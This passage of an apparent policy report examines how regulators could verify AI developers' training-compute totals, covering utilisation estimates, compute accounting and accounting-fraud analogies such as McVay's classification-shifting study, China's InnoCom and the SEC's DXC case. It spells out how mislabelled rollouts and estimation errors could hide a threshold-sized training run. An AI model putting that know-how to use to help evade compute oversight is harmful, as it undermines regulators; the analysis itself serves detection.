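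Many companies will have chip-hours for their inference but no direct count of FLOP, which makes utilisation the main uncertainty. The example developer's 350 million chip-hours could serve 504 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation but only 126 trillion at 10%. The verifier can avoid estimating utilisation by measuring how many tokens a few of the company's machines serve per hour with a typical mix of requests. That measurement has to be recent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent capacity. A year-old serving rate would greatly overestimate the chip-hours needed to serve the same tokens, and the company could easily book other jobs as inference within the excess.

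Monthly figures also help here. In the month when the example developer generated its rollouts, its customers used 42 trillion tokens, as in any other month. The recorded rate would fall by about a third, from 1.44 million tokens per inference chip-hour to 0.97 million. A software fault or a slower model could also cause such a drop, but the company's engineers would almost certainly have noticed and written about it at the time.

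### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is stricter than analytical review, which checks only whether a total looks reasonable, because the company has to explain nearly all of its capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the procedure, in which the company declares its workloads and the verifier confirms them by re-running samples or by other means. The two sides then subtract the confirmed work from the total work the chips could have done. The company passes if the remainder is too small for a prohibited training run.

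At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, or 7.9% of the example developer's annual capacity. The developer would therefore have to account for more than 92% of its capacity to rule out a hidden run of that size, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The procedure is designed to find work that a company did not declare. Rollouts labelled "inference" are declared work, and they account for capacity just as customer requests do. A verifier checking a training total therefore has to add a column to the account showing where each job's output went. Compute accounting still helps detect false labels, because a company that removes a job from one category has to put it in another, where the token check or a re-run can test it.

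*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three ways to do the subtraction when the verifier relies on measurements taken outside the chips.

| Method | How the verifier measures capacity used | How the verifier converts declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours in which chips were active | Declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation) |
| Estimate operations from power | Operations, calculated from power draw | Declared FLOP × an allowed ratio for repeated calculations |
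| Match power patterns | Hours in which chips were active | Hours whose readings fit a confirmed workload |

Electricity meters on each group of servers could count active chip-hours. Converting declared FLOP into chip-hours is much harder, because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

### When the error is larger than a training run

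The first method shows how an honest company can fail the test. The verifier has to assume that the company worked efficiently. Otherwise, a company that ran its declared job faster than expected would have spare hours for something else. Suppose the verifier thinks a good team could reach 50% utilisation in pre-training. The example developer declares 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier credits it with

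7.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 42 million chip-hours.

But the company ran its chips at 40% utilisation and used 52 million chip-hours, about 10 million more than an estimate assuming 50% would predict. The estimate leaves those hours unexplained, although the company hid nothing. At 50% utilisation, they would be enough for 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

The problem grows with the size of the fleet. The next table shows how large an error in the verifier's estimate of average utilisation would account for as much compute as a threshold-sized run.

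| Fleet | FLOP in a year at 40% | Error equal to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Error equal to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example developer, 100,000 chips | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 percentage points | 0.32 points |
| OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, 1.74 million chips | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.18 points | 0.018 points |

Pedersen and colleagues tested a chip-counter method on Nvidia's clusters. For large groups of jobs, its results differed from the training software's figures by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Errors of that size could hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the example developer's fleet and many such runs in OpenAI's. Random errors across thousands of jobs would partly cancel out, but a wrong assumption about the best achievable utilisation pushes every estimate in the same direction.

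Estimating operations from power draw avoids this problem, but the estimate includes calculations that chips repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a company that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier allows for that much repetition, a company that repeats nothing could hide extra computation equal to half of what it declared. If the verifier allows for none, an honest company that saves memory in the usual way cannot account for a third of its operations. Ordinary inference involves little or no such repetition, so the method works better for chips used for inference than for chips used for training.

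A verifier who matches power patterns doesn't need a general assumption about utilisation, because they compare each job with a recording of the same job on similar hardware. However, a company might be able to fit the work into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open question. The paper also suggests combining the pattern with an assumption that the work is done efficiently, since a change that made a job much faster would probably alter its power draw.

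A verifier can reduce all these errors by narrowing what it has to account for. If physical limits on the links between chips rule out large training runs on part of a fleet, the verifier can exclude that part from its search for a hidden run without knowing its utilisation. If 40,000 of the example developer's chips were limited in this way, an error equal to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the other 60,000 would be 5.3 percentage points instead of 3.2. The 40,000 chips could still generate training data, so their output would need a separate check. The signed compute receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would remove the need for most of the estimates and would not have to reveal a model's exact total.

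## Expense misclassification in corporate accounts and how it was detected

Companies were moving costs between categories long before anyone reported training compute, a practice accountants call classification shifting. A manager moves an expense out of a subtotal that investors watch and into a line they tend to disregard, so the subtotal improves while profit stays the same. *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006) gives the example of Borden, a food company that included $192 million of marketing expenses in a restructuring charge, which is meant for the one-off cost of reorganising a business. The SEC determined that the marketing expenses belonged with ordinary running costs.

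Companies can improve reported results by booking revenue early, which lowers later profit, or by cutting research spending, which can mean fewer products in future. Classification shifting has neither drawback, and auditors may put less effort into finding an error that leaves profit unchanged.

### Predicting a company's core earnings

McVay looked for the practice in a large database of company accounts. The watched subtotal was core earnings, measured as a share of sales and before depreciation:

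core earnings = (sales − cost of goods sold − selling, general and administrative expenses) ÷ sales

Core earnings leave out special items, which are unusual or infrequent costs such as restructuring charges, merger fees and asset write-offs. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, core expenses of $90 million and special items of $5 million. If it moves $1 million from core expenses to special items, its core earnings rise from 10% to 11% of sales, while its profit after special items stays at $5 million.

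An outsider sees only the figures after any such move, so McVay predicted what each company's core earnings should have been. The prediction used the previous year's core earnings, the ratio of sales to operating assets, sales growth, and the current and previous years' accruals (the part of profit that has not yet passed through the company's bank account). The sample, drawn from data for 1988 to 2003, had 76,901 firm-years, each one company in one year. McVay fitted the model separately to 599 combinations of industry and year, and left each company out of the calculation that predicted its own result. The typical model explained 78% of the variation in core earnings.

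The next step compared the prediction errors with special items:

reported core earnings − predicted core earnings = a + b × special items

Both sides of the equation are measured as shares of sales. McVay estimated *b* at 0.022, so each dollar of special items was associated with core earnings 2.2 cents higher than predicted. If shifting explains the whole difference, about 2.2% of special items were misclassified ordinary expenses. That is $287,000 per firm-year across the sample, and $1.66 million where special items were at least 5% of sales. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but special items explained only 0.03% of the variation in the prediction errors.

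A restructuring can also make a company more efficient, which would raise core earnings without any mislabelling. McVay therefore checked whether the gain reversed the following year, as it should if misclassified expenses returned to core expenses. The change in core earnings that year was lower than predicted by 1.0 cent per dollar of the earlier special items. The shortfall was 2.6 cents at companies with no special items in the second year. Companies that had them again showed no shortfall on average, which suggests that they shifted expenses a second time.

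The method misses a company that misclassifies the same expense every year, because the expense never returns to its proper category. McVay notes that Eastman Kodak reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten out of 12 years.

McVay also read the accounts of large US companies for 190 firm-years with large special items. Core earnings were 27 cents higher than predicted for each dollar of charges, such as merger costs, in which companies could easily include ordinary expenses. There was no significant difference for charges in which they could not easily do so, such as a written-off factory.

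### Shifting to meet a forecast

Stock analysts usually leave special items out of their earnings forecasts, so moving an expense into that category can help a company meet the forecast. Of the 42,464 firm-years with a forecast, 20,606 met it exactly or beat it by one cent a share. McVay estimated that these companies had shifted 4.2% of their special items, compared with 1.5% for the rest.

High-growth companies accounted for nearly all of the difference. Those that just met the forecast had shifted an estimated 16.2% of their special items, while other companies that just met it had shifted no more than average. Investors punish growth companies severely for missing a forecast, so their managers had the most to gain. When McVay compared all companies that met the forecast with all that missed it, the difference disappeared. This suggests that the result reflected managers' efforts to reach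 the forecast, not just good performance.

### The dispute over accruals

McVay's main result depends on including the current year's accruals in the model that predicts core earnings. They help because companies with special items are often doing badly, and very negative accruals are a sign of that. But a write-off is both a special item and an accrual. If it is a weaker sign of how the rest of the business is doing than other accruals are, the model will predict core earnings that are too low, and the company will appear to have shifted expenses when it has not.

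McVay repeated the test with other treatments of accruals, and the sign of the result changed.

| Accruals used in the prediction | Core earnings above or below prediction, per dollar of special items |
|---|---|
| All | 2.2 cents above |
| All except an estimate of those from special items | 3.2 cents below |
| Only those before special items | 6.9 cents below |
| None | 17.4 cents below |

According to McVay, the model without accruals predicts earnings that are too high for struggling companies, and this error outweighs any effect of shifting expenses. Some evidence of shifting remained in the 190 hand-checked firm-years, even without accruals. Core earnings were 9 cents above prediction for each dollar of the suspect charges, though this was only weakly significant, and the reversal a year later was strong. McVay still calls the study's reliance on an imperfect model a limitation.

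*Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting* (Fan, Barua and colleagues, 2010) used quarterly special items, which can show a shift that annual figures would dilute. A British paper with the same main title reports that managers were more likely to label recurring costs as non-recurring when this let them show a rise in core earnings. It found no sign that they did so to avoid a core loss.

Abdalla and Clubb (2024), in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, tested the suspected bias directly with an improved model. They rejected the hypothesis that including accruals causes the bias and found strong evidence of classification shifting. Their estimates of the shifted expenses also helped forecast later earnings in the way misclassified ordinary costs should.

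There therefore seems to be good evidence that classification shifting occurs and is linked to targets. The 2.2% figure is much less certain, and because it is an average, it cannot be used to identify which companies shifted expenses.

A verifier who predicts compute could make the kind of mistake McVay worried about. Suppose the verifier predicts a company's inference from the number of chips in its serving pool. If the company runs rollouts on those chips and adds more chips to make room for them, the predicted inference rises along with the mislabelled work, and the gap between predicted and reported inference shrinks. Predicting from the tokens served to customers, as described earlier, avoids this.

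### Ordinary expenses relabelled as research

Companies can also misclassify other expenses as research and development. According to McVay, the drug company Nektar Therapeutics announced in 2005 that it would restate $27.6 million of selling, general and administrative expenses that it had booked as research over three years.

Tax incentives give companies a direct reason to misclassify expenses as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured how companies responded to InnoCom, a Chinese programme that lowers a company's whole tax rate once its research spending passes a set share of sales. This makes InnoCom closer to a compute threshold than the US research credit, which grows with each qualifying dollar.

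From 2008, a qualifying company in China paid 15% tax on its profits instead of 25%. To qualify, it had to spend at least 3%, 4% or 6% of sales on research, depending on its size. A medium-sized company with sales of 100 million yuan and a 4% threshold would need to spend 4 million on research. If it spent only 3 million, it could reach the threshold by relabelling 1 million yuan of office costs as research. If it also met the programme's other conditions, its tax on profits of 10 million yuan would fall from 2.5 million to 1.5 million.

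Chen and colleagues used tax returns to detect companies relabelling other administrative expenses as research. Unusually many companies reported research spending just above their threshold for a tax cut. They could have done more research to qualify, but their other administrative expenses, the category under which Chinese accounting rules also put research, dropped sharply at the same thresholds, as they would if companies had moved costs from one to the other. To check that the tax cut caused the clustering, Chen and colleagues also looked at foreign-owned companies, which had little reason to join the tax-cut programme before 2008.

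Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company chooses between doing more research and relabelling other expenses as research. They fitted it to these patterns and estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. Companies could easily put a real expense in the wrong category, and an auditor might not notice this in any single company. Inventing an expense was harder because the tax authority held invoices from both sides of each transaction.

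A compute regulator could likewise combine two signs. A cluster of reported training totals just below 10²⁶ FLOP can have an innocent explanation, but relabelling would become the more likely explanation if the same developers also reported unusually high inference compute for the number of tokens they served.

Chen and colleagues also found that when relabelling is common, a threshold can encourage real research better than an ordinary credit. With a threshold, the authorities can concentrate on the companies that apply for the lower rate, instead of watching every company that claims a credit. For compute, the corresponding group would be developers whose models fall just below the threshold.

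### DXC's "integration" costs

The studies above infer mislabelling from patterns across many companies, while an SEC enforcement case shows how it happened at one, DXC Technology. DXC, an IT services company formed by a merger in 2017, published an adjusted profit that left out certain costs of the merger, other acquisitions and the separation of one of its businesses. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023), DXC also left out tens of millions of dollars of other expenses. This raised its adjusted net income by at least $24 million to $30 million, or about 5%, in each of three quarters in 2018 and 2019.

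DXC's business units proposed which costs to exclude, and a financial planning group approved the exclusions. An approved cost was left out of the unit's internal results, so the unit looked more profitable. The planning group did not require a written reason and often kept no record of its own. As staff left, nobody could tell who had approved some of the exclusions or why, but the costs stayed excluded in later quarters.

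At the end of each quarter, the planning group sent the controller's staff, who prepared the published accounts, a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of lines and no adequate descriptions. Some planners thought the controller's staff decided which costs qualified, but the controller's staff thought the planners had already checked them.

An assistant controller repeatedly objected. In one quarter, the disputed items included $19 million of internal labour. The company published its results without supplying the breakdown the assistant controller had asked for.

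The largest example in the order is the closure of a data centre, which DXC booked as $38 million of "integration" costs over six quarters. The company combined two facilities that had belonged to the merged businesses, so the explanation given to the assistant controller was technically correct. But the landlord had said before the merger that it would not renew the lease, so DXC would have had to move anyway and the cost was unrelated to the merger.

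The SEC found that DXC's controls failed because the company had no policy for adjusted figures and lacked adequate procedures for checking them against its public description. Staff had circulated drafts of a policy, but the company did not adopt one. The order found negligence, which is enough to violate the provisions concerned even without proof that anyone intended to mislead investors. DXC agreed to pay $8 million and introduce a policy and controls, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2023).

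The same weaknesses could arise in an AI company's job records. Engineers might assume that the compliance team checks the labels, while the compliance team receives a list of 100,000 jobs and assumes that the engineers have checked them. For a large run labelled "research", a verifier could look for the equivalent of the landlord's notice, such as a plan written before the run that names the model it was meant to produce.

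The SEC compared DXC's costs with DXC's own published definition, so it did not have to settle what counts as an integration cost in general. A developer's written classification policy could serve the same purpose where a law leaves the boundary between categories of compute unclear.

### Hours charged to the wrong government contract

Government contractors face a similar problem with their employees' time. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Defense says the risk is greatest under contracts that reimburse a company's costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the company agrees on a price in advance and bears any overrun.

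Suppose a contractor has one fixed-price contract and one cost-reimbursement contract, and its engineers spend 1,000 hours on the fixed-price work at $100 an hour. If their timesheets charge those hours to the cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays an extra $100,000. The contractor's total payroll is the same either way, so checking it would not reveal the mischarging. The DoD OIG also lists charging for employees who do not exist and substituting one kind of worker for another. It says weak timekeeping and payroll controls create the opportunity.

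The rules are meant to ensure that labour is classified while the work is going on. *What to expect from a DCAA floor check*, a guide from the consultancy Redstone GCI, explains that the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) expects a timekeeping system to identify each employee's labour by cost objective, meaning the contract or other activity the work was for, and charge it to that objective. The agency's auditors also make unannounced visits, known as floor checks, to test whether the records are accurate. An auditor who finds an engineer at work can ask what the task is and compare the answer with the timesheet.

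A verifier could do something similar on a cluster by picking a machine and a moment at random, then asking the company to show which job is running, how it is labelled and where its output is going. This method is more likely to pick long jobs that use many chips, so a verifier checking machines running jobs labelled "inference" would need the same 63 checks as when sampling finished jobs by chip-hours.

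The checks would have to be spread over the year. If the company generated all its rollouts in one month, inspecting 63 machines on a single day in another month would find none of them.

A floor check has an advantage over an audit of old records because the people who submitted the job are still there to explain it, and the connection to the learner is still open. A floor check cannot show what will happen to the output, so the verifier would still need to trace it.

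### How far the comparison with compute holds

The accounting cases resemble compute relabelling most closely in that the labels don't change the total. They did not affect DXC's official net income, the Chinese companies' administrative expenses or the contractor's payroll, just as relabelling compute does not affect a developer's total chip-hours.

In both corporate accounts and compute accounts, the people who choose the label know more about the work than the people who check it. McVay points out that a company can pass off normal severance pay as part of a restructuring, and that the paperwork may be too general for an auditor to tell. A training rollout is hard to distinguish from a customer's inference request for much the same reason.

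The evidence on thresholds can also be applied to compute accounts, with some caution. McVay's growth companies and the Chinese taxpayers both seem to have moved costs between categories when a small change brought a large reward. A developer just above 10²⁶ FLOP is in the same position, except that it wants a lower figure rather than a higher one. Its incentive is harder to judge, because a lower tax rate is worth a known sum, while the burden of regulation is hard to estimate and some developers may not mind it.

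The comparison is weakest for statistical detection, because there are so few frontier developers. With the same effect size and scatter in the data, McVay would have needed about 14,500 firm-years to reach ordinary statistical significance, and five frontier developers would take 2,900 years to produce that many annual reports.

Better records can partly make up for a small number of companies. When McVay separated the suspect charges from the others in the hand-checked sample, the effect was so much clearer that about 40 firm-years would have been enough to detect it. Five developers could supply that many in eight years. The figure is only illustrative, because McVay chose companies with unusually large special items, but it suggests that a regulator would learn more from detailed job records at a few developers than from summary totals at many.

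McVay's check on the following year would also be hard to repeat for compute. It works because a company that hides an ordinary expense usually has to pay it again. A developer that books rollouts as inference for one model can do the same for the next, so its figures would look consistent from year to year, as Kodak's did.

The last difference is in the evidence for the amount. An expense normally has an invoice or a payroll record, so Nektar could state the misclassified sum as $27.6 million. Invoices for rented chips list hours and dollars, which someone has to convert into FLOP, and the result depends on the utilisation rate assumed. The example developer's 14 million chip-hours of rollouts come to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation, 2 × 10²⁵ at 40% and 2.5 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Counting the rollouts would put its model above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold at all three rates, but by only 5% at the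 lowest. A verifier could prove that the label was wrong and still have to argue about whether the correction takes a model over the threshold.
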